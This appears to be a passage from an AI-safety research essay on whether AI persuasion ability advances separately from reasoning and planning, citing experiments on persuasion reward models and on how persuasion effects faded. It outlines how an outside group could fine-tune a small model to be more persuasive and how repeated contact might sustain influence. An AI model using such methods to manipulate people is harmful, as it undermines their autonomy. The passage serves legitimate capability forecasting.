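The evidence favors the view that persuasion is released separately from the other capabilities, at least in short conversations with people. The largest measured gains came from a change to a model that does not reason at length, from a prompt, and from a reward model built for persuasion. Longer thinking does not consistently help even when the target is another model, which is the easiest case to test. I expect a jump in reasoning to improve planning well before persuasion, though an experiment that switched thinking on and off with human participants could show otherwise.

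Capabilities that are released separately may still arrive close together. Suppose that reasoning training improves planning by one order of magnitude but doesn't affect persuasion, and that a reward model like the one from 2025 improves persuasion by 1.3 orders of magnitude but doesn't affect planning. Reasoning training would put planning ahead, and the reward model would then more than cancel that lead without any further pretraining. The 2025 team trained its reward model through OpenAI's fine-tuning service and applied it to a model small enough to run on many laptops. An outside group with enough recorded conversations could do the same while a developer was still studying the improvement in planning.

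Planning may matter more when persuasion takes longer. The conversations in these experiments typically lasted 9 to 14 minutes, and their effects faded. When the 2026 team surveyed participants again after 5 to 10 months, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. Keeping somebody persuaded may therefore take repeated contact, in which a model has to remember objections, decide when to return to them and build trust. Researchers could test this by having one hybrid model talk to some people once and to others every week for two months. Thinking would be on for half of each group, with the length and delay of replies held equal. If thinking helped only in the weekly conversations, a jump in reasoning would make models better at lasting persuasion while barely changing their scores on today's short tests.
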